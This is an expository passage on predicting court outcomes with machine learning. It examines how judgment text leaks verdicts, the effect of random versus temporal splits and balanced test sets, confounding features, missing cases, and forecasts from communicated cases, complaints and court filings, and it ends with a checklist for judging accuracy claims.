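The highest scores came from France. In *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (2017), Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues used 126,865 rulings of the Court of Cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly. Its two main outcomes are to reject an appeal (*rejet*) or to quash the decision below (*cassation*). An SVM using word counts chose correctly among six possible outcomes in 97 per cent of cases, compared with about 54 per cent for always predicting rejection. A follow-up by a larger team, *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (2017), combined several SVMs and reached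 an average F1 of 0.98. In 2026, *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation*, which studies the court's decisions one legal argument at a time, still described this as the closest earlier work.

The researchers knew that the text of the rulings revealed the outcome, so they tried to remove the clues. They first deleted outcome words such as "cassation". They then checked the 20 most informative remaining words and deleted the verb forms they found there, such as "casse" ("quashes"). Finally, they looked at the most informative phrases of two and three words, hoping to find facts that a lawyer might use to predict the ruling. Instead they found fragments such as "et pour être" ("and in order to be"), which they describe as formulaic expressions typical of particular rulings.

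Şulea and colleagues' own check suggests that their model beat those for other courts because the text still revealed the outcome. The court uses different standard wording when it quashes a decision and when it rejects an appeal, and deleting a few words does not remove the rest of the formula. Şulea and colleagues offer a more complicated explanation, that French judges have less freedom of interpretation and are therefore more predictable. A party preparing an appeal would not have the court's wording to feed into the model.

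### How the result gets into the facts

Deleting the ruling and its vocabulary is not enough to keep the outcome out of the text. Medvedeva and McBride explain that the rest of the judgment is not a neutral record of what was known beforehand. The parties usually give different accounts and revise them in response to each other, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. If the facts are in dispute, the court has to decide which version to believe, so the "facts" in the judgment are partly a decision. Judges also include only the facts that matter under the legal rules they have chosen to apply.

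Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker for theft, and the worker claims that the dismissal was unfair. A tribunal that agrees may describe at length how the manager refused to look at the shift records, while one that disagrees may mention the records briefly and focus on the camera footage. Even if both accounts are accurate and avoid words such as "unfair", a model trained on thousands of judgments can learn that long descriptions of a manager's omissions tend to go with wins for the worker.

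The wording of a judgment can also hint at the outcome. "The claimant failed to provide evidence" and "the claimant did not have the evidence" may describe the same situation, but judges are more likely to write the first when they are about to reject the claim. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how well tone alone predicts the outcomes of American lawsuits. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tone alone gave AUCs of 0.72 and 0.66 on facts that judges wrote after a trial, and 0.57 and 0.54 on facts from plaintiffs' complaints, which are written before any decision.

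Cases that reach trial differ from those at an earlier stage, so who wrote the facts may not explain the whole difference. Tone also made up the smaller part of what a full model could learn from the same texts. Still, such a large difference between complaints and trial judgments would be hard to explain if judges' wording did not reflect the result.

A language model used to extract the facts can still include the outcome. In the first version of the same American dataset, the extracted facts contained verdicts, damages awards and back pay. Between 17 and 22 per cent of the opinions in each group dealt entirely with events after the outcome, such as disputes about lawyers' fees. The researchers needed six rounds of revised instructions and an extra filter to remove this material.

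### The critics

Two legal scholars, Pasquale and Cashwell, made an early and detailed critique of the 2016 Strasbourg study in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018). They object first to the word "predict", comparing the study to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional report on what was on the judge's plate at the time. Their second objection concerns the judges' selection of facts.

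Aletras and colleagues had anticipated this. They described the facts section as a possibly crude stand-in for the parties' own documents, which they could not get, and gave three reasons why it might be good enough. The Strasbourg court has limited powers to investigate and mostly relies on facts that national courts have established. It has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. And in most cases the parties dispute only the legal significance of the facts.

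These reasons are somewhat persuasive for a court like Strasbourg, but much less so for a trial court or an employment tribunal, which has to decide whom to believe. Even at Strasbourg, they concern whether the facts are accurate, and accurate facts can still leak the outcome if their selection, emphasis or wording differs slightly with it. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that the study offers no evidence of how closely the facts section resembles what the parties wrote beforehand, which would have been the relevant test.

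Pasquale and Cashwell also criticise the choice of cases. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave only 891 judgments on the merits. Most of the rejected applications failed on procedural rules, such as the duty to try the national courts first, and do not appear in the database. The study also left out the two-thirds of decisions that were not in English, which they find strange for a method that ignores meaning. Leaving them out was practical, since phrase counts in French and English have almost nothing in common, but it makes the sample less representative.

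The selection of cases matters most for the study's theoretical conclusion. The model predicted outcomes better from the facts section than from the section on legal arguments, which alone gave the right outcome only 62 per cent of the time. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But as Pasquale and Cashwell note, the sample excludes most of the cases that legal rules alone had settled. Judges also write the facts with the law in mind.

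Missing text also weakens the comparison, because a model with no text for most cases would do badly even if the legal arguments were predictive. The legal section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases. Aletras and colleagues explain that the Court had found these applications inadmissible, which counts as "no violation". But only 292 cases in the balanced dataset were non-violations, so at least 68 violation cases must have lacked the section for some other reason, possibly because the search patterns failed to find it.

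Medvedeva and McBride's survey of 171 English-language papers from 2014 to August 2023 extended the criticism to the whole field. China accounted for 78 of the papers and the Strasbourg court for at least 27. Twelve papers used suitable data, seven of them text and the rest coded variables. Three more might have qualified, but their data was private. The survey relied on each paper's own description of its data, so the count may be slightly off, but a few misclassified papers would not change the overall finding.

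Kapoor and colleagues identify this as data leakage, a well-known fault that affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. Their summary of the survey is a little too strong, though, because they say the faulty papers use text that contains the verdict. Most of the systems in the survey read only the facts section, where leakage is harder to see and remove.

Medvedeva and McBride also found a less obvious form of the problem in a system for Strasbourg fair-trial cases. The user answers a series of questions, and the system works out the ruling from the answers. Only a judge can settle some of those questions, so the user has to supply part of the decision that the system is supposed to predict.

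Under their remedy, researchers can keep training on judgments, which may contain useful patterns, as long as they test on material from before the decision. This rules out CAIL2018 and similar collections as benchmarks for forecasting. They argue that the most reliable test is to forecast pending cases and wait for the rulings.

### The same cases before and after the ruling

The most direct way to estimate the effect of judicial text is to test the same type of model on two descriptions of the same cases. Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights, using the facts section of the final decision and the communicated case, which the Court publishes before it rules. They trained and tested separate models on each description. The table shows macro-F1 for two of their three model types, an SVM trained on phrases and a hierarchical BERT model like that of Chalkidis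 and colleagues.

| Test year | BERT, facts in the final decision | BERT, communicated case | SVM, facts in the final decision | SVM, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite BERT's 2019 scores of 0.92 on the judgment facts and 0.64 on the facts published beforehand, the largest gap of the five years. The gap was still large from 2016 to 2018, at between 0.16 and 0.18. In 2020 the scores on final decisions fell sharply, and BERT did slightly better on the communicated cases. The researchers checked text length, vocabulary and the mix of countries but could not explain the change. The scores on communicated cases were much steadier from year to year.

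BERT, the more powerful model, beat the SVM by 0.05 to 0.13 on final decisions from 2016 to 2019, but the two were practically equal on communicated cases. BERT's advantage therefore seems to have come from cues that appear only in the final text. Researchers in this field rank new models by their scores on judgments, but a model that scores better on such a benchmark may be no better at forecasting.

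The SVM's 100 most influential phrases averaged 2.5 words for final decisions and 1.4 words for communicated cases. The longer phrases also suggest that the model was picking up standard judicial wording in final decisions, although the averages alone do not prove this.

Facts sections are also longer than communicated cases, at about 2,000 words against 1,800. To check whether this mattered, the researchers cut text from the middle of the facts sections until the lengths matched. The SVM's scores changed little, from 0.79 to 0.83 for 2019 and from 0.78 to 0.77 for 2018.

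Leakage does not explain the whole gap. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the final decision also includes the government's account and the Court's findings. Consistent with this, models that read communicated cases were better at recognising violations than non-violations. The labels may also have contributed, because the researchers labelled applications "no violation" if the Court had rejected them as clearly unfounded. Those rejections are admissibility decisions, a different type of document from judgments, so a model may have gained some accuracy just by learning to tell the two types apart.

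### What happens when researchers remove the clues

Few courts publish anything like communicated cases, so most researchers cannot repeat this experiment. Watson and colleagues instead looked for leakage in the published decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. They removed what they found and measured how much the scores fell.

The study used 13,253 judgments on 33,158 separate claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. For each claim, the model received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. Language models had written both from the judgments, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries. The possible labels were win, loss and other. "Loss" included claims that the worker withdrew or settled, although a worker who settles may well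 have received money.

The language model DeepSeek also extracted the outcomes of 32,030 claims from the judgments to create training labels. A human expert read the full judgments for the other 1,128 claims, which formed the test set, and recorded their outcomes. No judgment contributed claims to both sets. Two doctoral students in employment law then predicted the test outcomes from the same short summaries that the models received, and marked any that revealed the answer. Between them, they marked 289 claims, or 26 per cent, even though the summaries were supposed to exclude the result.

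The best model used three-word phrases with TF-IDF weights. Most models did better on the marked claims than on the unmarked ones. The exception was a model that used only single words, which could not recognise phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

The researchers then asked DeepSeek which of the 5,000 phrases that the best model used plausibly gave away the outcome. It flagged 200, or 4 per cent, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". In three separate experiments, they trained a model on the 200 phrases alone, hid the phrases from the original model at test time, and trained a new model without them.

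| Model or forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, without examples | 0.47 |
| Human experts | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, with five examples | 0.54 |
| Model trained on the 200 flagged phrases only | 0.56 |
| Original model, flagged phrases hidden at test | 0.61 |
| New model, trained without the flagged phrases | 0.62 |
| Original model, all phrases | 0.62 |

Always predicting a loss would score only about 0.22. The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the human experts and come close to the full model. The students spent about a minute and a half on each claim, while the models were trained on more than 30,000 labelled examples and could learn how often each type of claim succeeds, so the result does not show that the models understood employment law better than the students.

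In the two masking experiments, however, the score changed little. Hiding the flagged phrases at test time lowered it from 0.623 to 0.609, and retraining without them raised it to 0.616. Watson and colleagues conclude, against the stronger sceptics, that models use these shortcuts when available but can still draw useful signal from the rest of the text without them. They argue that researchers should check judgments for leakage but need not discard them.

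The conclusion is reasonable as practical advice, but the experiment is weak evidence that the remaining signal is legitimate. If a summary contains the same clue in several forms, removing one of them will hardly change the score. Without "claimant failed to", a model can still learn from other wording, and above all from which facts the judge chose to mention. In the warehouse example, the long description of the manager's omissions would survive the masking. One would expect a small drop whether the rest of the text contained real legal signal or more leakage.

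It is also unclear whether the 200 phrases were the right ones. A law professor and a doctoral student independently judged whether 30 phrases leaked the outcome, and they agreed on only 73 per cent of them. DeepSeek's classification matched the student's 67 per cent of the time and the professor's 53 per cent. Watson and colleagues argue that the list need not be exact as long as it contains many revealing phrases. Such a list can show that these phrases matter, but if it misses many of them, it cannot show that little leakage remains.

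Some flagged phrases may not be leakage. "Unauthorised deduction from", one of the strongest signs of a win, is also part of the usual name for a claim about withheld wages, and a worker could have written it on the claim form. If such claims often succeed, knowing that would help a real forecast. The score of 0.56 from the flagged phrases therefore probably reflects both leakage and information that a worker would have had from the start.

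Watson and colleagues argue that earlier documents may lack information that later influences the judge, so a lower score on them does not measure leakage alone. At Strasbourg, for example, the communicated case does not include the government's reply, which would be available to both parties well before the ruling. A forecast at that later stage could legitimately use the reply and might score higher than 0.64. The reason for the lower score does not matter to an applicant who wants a forecast when the case is communicated, since neither the government's reply nor the judges' wording exists yet.

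Separating the two effects for the Employment Tribunal would require the forms on which workers state their claims and employers respond, which remain largely inaccessible to researchers. With those forms, researchers could train one model on them and another on the judgments for the same claims, then measure how much of the gap closes as they add the later evidence.

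## Test designs that overstate accuracy

The choice of test cases, the split between training and test data, and the baseline can each make a model look better than it is, even if it reads only documents written before the decision. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from European Court of Human Rights judgments, whose text also reveals the outcome.

### Random splits

Suppose 300 people complain about the same overcrowded prison, and the European Court of Human Rights rules on their cases over several years. If researchers choose test cases at random, some of these rulings will land in the training set and others in the test set, and a model can score well just by recognising the prison's name. A random split also gives the model examples of the judges, case law and political conditions from the same period as the test cases, whereas a real forecaster has only earlier cases to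 learn from.

The follow-up to Aletras and colleagues' study averaged 75 per cent accuracy over nine articles of the Convention and also measured this effect. On the three articles with the most cases, its models averaged 77 per cent with random splits. The researchers then trained models on judgments up to 2013 and tested them on judgments from 2014–2015 and 2016–2017. They also tested a ten-year gap by training on cases up to 2005 and testing on cases from 2016–2017. Average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, and longer gaps made the task harder. Half the cases in each set were violations, so the margin over guessing shrank from 27 points to between 8 and 18.

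Smaller training sets explain little of the fall in accuracy in the first two tests, because a random split with equally few training cases scored almost as well as the original. The smaller sets probably matter more for the ten-year gap, which left only 112 training cases on Article 3 instead of 356. Accuracy on Article 8, which covers private life and correspondence, dropped a lot over that gap, perhaps because the ways people communicate changed so much.

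Including later cases in the training data does not always improve results by much. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, studied Strasbourg cases on the right to a fair trial. For each test year from 1979 to 2022, they trained some models on all earlier cases and others on the same number of cases drawn at random from before and after that year. Three of the four types of model did better with the random cases, but the difference was much smaller from 2000 onwards. It also made little difference whether models were trained on the previous five years of cases or as many as 35, which suggests that this area of law had been fairly stable.

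Machine learning researchers call such changes over time temporal concept drift. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (2022) found that scores on several document collections dropped when it replaced random splits with chronological ones. The size of the drop depends on events, so readers can't correct a random-split score by a standard amount. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* divides its Ukrainian decisions at the start of 2014 and 2022, the years Russia annexed Crimea and began its full-scale invasion, and cautions that courts in calmer countries may show a different pattern.

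The remedy is a temporal split, which means training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, preferably for several test years. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), which predicts how much compensation the Strasbourg court awards for suffering, trains on the earliest 70 per cent of judgments and tests on the latest 20 per cent. It also divides the 2,897 test judgments into 1,000 that resemble the training cases and 1,897 that are less like them, to show how well a model performs on unfamiliar cases. *ChronosLex* (2024) trains models on documents in chronological order to reduce the loss of accuracy on later cases.

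### Balanced test sets

Researchers often discard cases until each outcome makes up half of the data. This can be sensible for training. In the nine-article study, the cases on Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, included 1,230 violations and only 170 non-violations, so a model trained on all of them could be right 88 per cent of the time by always answering "violation". But if the test set is balanced too, the score measures accuracy on a different mix of outcomes from the one the court produces.

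Accuracy depends on the share of violations in the test set, v:

Accuracy = v × (share of violations the model gets right) + (1 − v) × (share of non-violations the model gets right)

Aletras and colleagues' best model was right 79 per cent of the time on a balanced set. The table shows what this would mean at three violation rates if the model were equally accurate on violations and non-violations. The second rate, 82 per cent, comes from the dataset that Steging and colleagues used. Other Strasbourg datasets have rates nearer two-thirds, partly because they count inadmissible applications as non-violations. The third, about 4 per cent, is a rough estimate for everyone who applies to the Court. In 2020 the Court processed 41,700 applications, according to Medvedeva and colleagues, and decided only 1,901 of them by judgment. The estimate assumes that about 80 per cent of those 1,901 succeeded.

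| Share of violations | Model's accuracy | Always predicting the more common outcome | "Violation" predictions that are right | "No violation" predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 50% | 79% | 79% |
| 82% | 79% | 82% | 94% | 45% |
| 4% | 79% | 96% | 14% | 99% |

The model's accuracy is the same in every row, but at a violation rate of 82 per cent it is less accurate than always predicting a violation, and most of its "no violation" predictions are wrong. At 4 per cent, six out of seven applicants it predicts will win would lose. The third row also depends on the optimistic assumption that the model would work equally well on applications unlike any in its training data.

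If a model is better at recognising one outcome than the other, its accuracy depends on the mix of outcomes in the test set. Steging and colleagues combined nine models, one for each article, and predicted a violation if any of the nine did. One version got 94 per cent of violations right but only 35 per cent of non-violations. Its accuracy was still about 89 per cent, because violations made up 91 per cent of the test cases. Another version answered "violation" 99.5 per cent of the time and was right 91 per cent of the time. On a balanced set, the first version would have scored about 65 per cent and the second about 50 per cent.

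Researchers can avoid this problem by balancing only the training set, testing on the court's real mix of outcomes, and reporting the score for each outcome separately. They can also correct the probabilities of a model trained on balanced data:

Corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of a violation / odds in the training set)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations gives a case a 40 per cent chance of a violation, which is odds of 0.67. If 82 per cent of real cases are violations, the odds are 4.56 among real cases and 1 in the training set, so the correction multiplies the model's odds by 4.56. The corrected odds are 3.04, or a 75 per cent chance, which changes the forecast from "no violation" to "violation". The correction works only if the model's probabilities were calibrated on balanced data and the real rate is known in advance.

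### Country, length and paragraph numbers

A model can also rely on features that correlate with an outcome in the dataset but have no legal bearing on it. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, looked for such features in the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues had used for their hierarchical BERT model. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications labeled "no violation", although the Court had rejected them, mostly on formal grounds, without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated.

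The inadmissible cases were laid out differently from judgments. A judgment puts the procedure section before the facts, so the facts might begin at paragraph 5 or 10, while the facts in an inadmissible case had lower paragraph numbers. Almost all the inadmissible cases also opened with a standard sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which a judgment puts in the procedure section. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case changed the model's prediction.

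When the researchers removed paragraph numbers from the test cases, the model's macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51. After they retrained it without the numbers, it scored 0.83. The original model had therefore relied heavily on the numbers, although other features of the text were just as useful. Some of those features may have been legally relevant, but others, such as the length of the facts, were probably further signs of inadmissibility.

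Santosh and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining distractions. They trained simple decision trees to find words that predicted the outcome, and an expert on the Court marked those with no legal significance. Next they trained the main model together with several smaller networks, which tried to work out the country, the length of the facts and the presence of the marked words from the main model's internal representation of the case. The main model's training minimised

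Error on the outcome − λ₁ × error on the country − λ₂ × error on the length − λ₃ × error on the marked words

where each λ sets how much that distraction matters. Because of the minus signs, the main model improves when the smaller networks fail, which pushes it to discard the information they need.

This hardly changed the model's score, which was 0.82. To see whether the model now relied on better evidence, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced it with those an expert had marked as relevant. The overlap was 30 per cent for the original model and 34 per cent after all the corrections, compared with 28 per cent for paragraphs picked at random. The researchers suspect that the model had come to rely on other irrelevant features that they had not found. This method, like the masking of phrases in the British employment study, removes only the clues that someone has identified.

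The researchers also found that a score can rise because many of the negative cases are easy. When a model predicts which articles a state violated, most cases do not involve a given article, and the model gets credit for not predicting a violation of it. On a dataset without inadmissible cases, a model that was given the articles the applicant had invoked had a macro-F1 of 0.68. The score fell to 0.59 when the researchers counted only cases in which the applicant had invoked the article, a measure closer to what an applicant wants to know.

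Whether a feature is a distraction depends on how people will use the model. Santosh and colleagues treat the country as a distraction, since judges should not decide a case based on which government is involved. Medvedeva and colleagues keep the country as a feature, because some countries violate particular rights more often and a forecaster would know which country the case concerns. Keeping it seems right for forecasting, although forecasts may fail when a country changes its practices. Paragraph numbers from a finished judgment are not useful for forecasting, because a forecaster would not have them.

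An easy check is to run a very simple method on the same cases. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared language models with a keyword search for the names of the possible answers, using court decisions from five countries. The search identified the document type of Dutch decisions correctly 96 per cent of the time, but it found nothing useful for predicting the outcome of French cases from the facts alone. On that task, seven of the models were right 30 to 41 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for always choosing the most common outcome. Most of the French cases came from the Court of Cassation, for which Şulea and colleagues had reported 97 per cent accuracy. The gap is large, though the two tests also differ in other ways, including the mix of outcomes and the language models' lack of specific training.

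### Cases that never reach the dataset

Most disputes end without a published judgment because the parties settle, the claimant gives up, or a court rejects the claim on a formal ground and does not publish its decision. The European Court of Human Rights' public database leaves out most of the applications that the Court rejects early. A model trained on the published cases can estimate how likely an applicant is to win if the case gets past that stage, but not whether the case will get past it.

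Case selection also limits systems that use suitable documents, such as JURI SAYS, a website that forecasts Strasbourg rulings from communicated cases. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes that the system may not predict every outcome accurately because it learned only from cases that reached the communication stage.

The cases missing from test data are rarely a random selection. Parties tend to settle clear disputes and fight over close ones, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984, so the cases that reach trial may be harder to predict than the rest. Selection can also make a court look more predictable. The US Supreme Court, for example, picks mostly cases that it will reverse. Medvedeva and McBride raise a similar concern about predicting appeals from lower-court rulings, since many losing parties never appeal and many courts publish only some of their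 decisions. An accuracy of 80 per cent on published appeals is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast the outcome for a client who is still deciding whether to appeal.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example of a tool used on a population that differs from its training data. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the United States, but in Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in the national data. A risk estimate based on the national rate would be far too high there.

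Researchers can reduce the problem by counting settlements and withdrawals as outcomes, as Lera and colleagues did with settlements, and by labelling inadmissible cases separately from those that failed on the merits. If data on the missing cases do not exist, researchers should at least state which disputes their score covers.

### Small tests and unequal comparisons

Stiglitz's language model was right in 46 of the 56 Supreme Court cases in the 2024 term, or 82 per cent. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is

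Standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

which here is about 5 points. The usual 95 per cent range extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 72 to 92 per cent. Always predicting reversal would have been right in 41 cases, or 73 per cent, which is just inside that range. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 250 cases, more than four terms of this size.

Comparing two forecasters on the same cases is more informative than comparing their separate ranges. McNemar's test does this by counting only the cases that one forecaster got right and the other got wrong. Ovcharov applied it to every pair of models, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and found a clear winner in only two of twelve tasks.

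More cases do not help if they all come from an unusual year, as 2020 seems to have been for Medvedeva and colleagues' models.

Trying many versions of a model also inflates the best score, as it did for the FantasySCOTUS crowds. The nine-article study compared 4,320 combinations of settings for each article and each part of the judgment, then measured the best combination's accuracy on the same cases used to choose it. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set avoids this, as long as the researchers look at the test set only once.

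Comparisons with people can also mislead. In the employment study by Watson and colleagues, the best model outscored doctoral students, who were given only the same short summaries as the model. That is a fair test of how much a summary reveals, but a lawyer advising a client would have the contract, the emails and the chance to ask questions.

Press reports often omit these distinctions. *The robot judge*, a Legal Futures article on Aletras and colleagues' study, describes the Strasbourg model's 79 per cent accuracy as similar to the 75 per cent that Ruger and colleagues' model achieved on the US Supreme Court. The 79 per cent comes from finished judgments in a balanced sample, while the 75 per cent comes from forecasts made before the court ruled, at a court that usually reverses.

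### A checklist for accuracy claims

1. Who would use the forecast, and at what stage? Did every document and variable in the test exist by then?
2. Did the court decide all the training cases before all the test cases?
3. How common is each outcome in the test set, and how common is it among the disputes the user will face?
4. How accurate is always predicting the most common outcome on the same test cases? How accurate is a simple model that uses only the country, the length of the text or a few keywords?
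5. How often is the model right for each outcome separately?
6. Which disputes are missing because the parties settled, the claimant withdrew, or the court rejected the claim early or did not publish its decision?
7. How many test cases were there, and from how many years? Did the researchers choose the model's settings on different cases?
8. If the model beat people, what information and how much time did they have?

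## Forecasts from documents that exist before the decision

Documents available before a ruling can include the court's own summary of a pending case, the complaint that opens a lawsuit, the lawyers' later briefs, the lower court's decision and the evidence. Each contains only part of what the judges will eventually know.

### Summaries of pending Strasbourg cases

Communicated cases, the European Court of Human Rights' summaries of pending applications, are the easiest pre-decision documents to obtain, because the Court has published those from 2000 onwards on its website. The Court's questions to the government often show how it classifies the complaint legally. The summaries leave out the government's side. The Court also doesn't write them for complaints that raise repetitive issues, so many routine cases, which may be the most predictable, are missing.

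*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the forecasting website of the same name, whose database held 4,929 communicated cases with known outcomes. Each month the system downloads the new documents, trains a model on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's rulings from the communicated cases alone. For cases that had no communicated version, the training data includes the facts sections of judgments from the past ten years. Training on this later wording does not invalidate the test, because the test documents contain none of it. The predictions appear only after the rulings, but the training data excludes those rulings, so the test is a fair simulation of forecasting.

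JURI SAYS was right 75 per cent of the time, but the paper gives no baseline. The nine-article study, which three of the same researchers also published in 2020, reported the same average accuracy, but it classified finished judgments.

In their 2021 follow-up, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues reported how many test cases ended each way, so their results can be compared with a simple rule of always predicting a violation. Their best forecasting model was right in 68 per cent of the 2018 cases and 67 per cent of the 2019 cases, while the rule would have been right in 60 and 58 per cent. In 2020, the model was right in 65 per cent of cases, which was worse than the rule.

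The follow-up may have scored below 75 per cent because it used less training data. After balancing, its training sets contained only 1,386 to 2,264 communicated cases, with no facts sections from other judgments. The researchers also put the accuracy of JURI SAYS at around 70 per cent in the follow-up, so the original 75 per cent may have been slightly too high.

### Complaints

Medvedeva and colleagues expect other early documents to be harder to use than communicated cases, because the Court writes communicated cases in a uniform way. They cite an experiment by Branting and colleagues that tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The text of the complaints gave a weighted F1 score of at most 0.52. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55. Adding the codes that intake staff used to classify the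 allegations raised it to 0.70, so a trained person's reading of the complaint supplied much of the useful information.

In larger lawsuits, lawyers write most complaints. A complaint is available from the day of filing and sets out what the defendant allegedly did, which laws this broke and what the plaintiff wants, but not the defendant's response. In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. For *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from American class actions filed between 2012 and 2022. They removed the introduction, which names the judge, and the background on the parties, so that the models would base their predictions on the claims.

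The best transformer was right 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent for always predicting a loss. Models did better with the allegations alone than with the plaintiff's facts and allegations together, for which the best score was 63 per cent. This was probably because the facts came first and the models could process only the beginning of a long text.

The 66.8 per cent mainly measures how well the model predicted whether the court record would show a settlement. About 99 per cent of the "wins" were settlements, and the "losses" were mostly dismissals that nobody opposed. Lera and colleagues point out that many private settlements reach the court record only as a voluntary dismissal, so some of these "losses" probably ended with a payment.

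The researchers also divided the cases at random instead of by date. In the version that scored 66.8 per cent, each allegation was a separate example, and they do not say whether they kept allegations from the same complaint together. If they did not, the model could have trained on one part of a complaint and been tested on another. Any such overlap probably made little difference, since the best model reached 66.0 per cent with one entry per complaint.

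The researchers examined which words influenced one of the models and found that, for an overtime claim, it relied most on "flsa", the abbreviation for the Fair Labor Standards Act. They also found that some areas of law were strongly associated with one outcome. A model can make many correct forecasts by recognising the type of claim and learning how such claims usually end, which is legitimate information for a forecast.

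Semo and colleagues also asked legal experts at their company and final-year law students to predict 200 of the outcomes. The experts and students were right 53.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "win". A model given only the first 2,048 word pieces of each text was right 63 per cent of the time. In an Indian study that Semo and colleagues describe, experts agreed with the judges in 94 per cent of cases, but those experts had the court's facts and reasoning.

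The human forecasters were also overconfident or underconfident more often than the model. Researchers can measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups the forecasts by confidence:

Expected calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

The error was 17.5 percentage points for the people and 5.1 for the model. The model's error fell to 2.3 points after temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a model's forecasts more or less confident.

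A complaint can also help to forecast how a judge will rule on a motion during the case. A motion asks the judge for a particular order, such as dismissing a claim, and a lawyer may want to know its chances before spending money on it. McConnell and colleagues (2021) used complaints to predict rulings on motions in civil lawsuits, and Medvedeva and McBride report that the predictions were 61 per cent accurate.

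### The record as a lawsuit proceeds

Lera and colleagues made a new forecast at every filing in a lawsuit. They used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 American states. These records are public, but researchers and litigants often have to pay for them. They omit settlement talks, the parties' private information and unfiled evidence.

At each filing, the system converts the whole record so far into an embedding. It then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended, and calculates how often the plaintiff won. These win rates were the five most useful inputs. Lawyers also compare a new case with earlier ones, but from memory and with fewer cases.

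The extra detail added less than one might expect. A model that used only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the status of motions, was right 58 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the full model. To see where the detail helped, the researchers measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

The pᵢ are the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and 1.10 if all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70, 20 and 10 per cent has an entropy of 0.80.

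In the most certain fifteenth of the forecasts, the two models disagreed only 3 per cent of the time, and the full model was right in 90 per cent of those disagreements. In the least certain fifteenth, they disagreed 45 per cent of the time, and the full model was no more accurate than the other. The extra information helped mainly in cases that were already fairly clear. Injury and other tort cases were the most predictable, while property, intellectual property and business disputes were the least predictable.

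Forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on. Average entropy was higher for later filings, but only because predictable cases tended to end early. Among cases of the same length, it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84. The parties may still learn a lot as a case proceeds, but the public record of a hard case seldom makes its outcome easier to predict.

The 61 per cent figure is an average over filings, so a lawsuit with 50 filings counts 50 times as much as one with a single filing. Since long lawsuits are harder to predict, accuracy per lawsuit may be higher. Two other features of the test could make forecasting look easier than it is. The dataset excludes unfinished lawsuits, so the most recent lawsuits in it are more likely to have been quick. One input also records whether a filing describes the case as "pending settlement", which a litigant would know too, but by then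 there is little left to forecast.

The outcome labels are a larger problem. Settlements make up 34 per cent of the cases, while an earlier study estimated a settlement rate of about two-thirds in two federal districts. The researchers attribute the difference to private settlements that courts recorded as dismissals, which appear in their data as losses for the plaintiff. Accuracy also fell to 54 per cent when they trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

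### Briefs and the quality of lawyering

Briefs are the written arguments that each side submits before a ruling. Together they cover both sides and the precedents each one relies on, but they exist only after the parties have spent a lot on the dispute. Researchers have also given Supreme Court briefs and argument transcripts to language models, as the next section describes.

Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, studied briefs from 444 employment cases in American federal courts. In each case a party had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. According to Medvedeva and McBride, the study's Matthews correlation was 0.48. If both outcomes were equally common and the model recognised them equally well, the conversion would be simple:

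Accuracy = (1 + Matthews correlation) / 2

A correlation of 0.48 would then correspond to an accuracy of 74 per cent.

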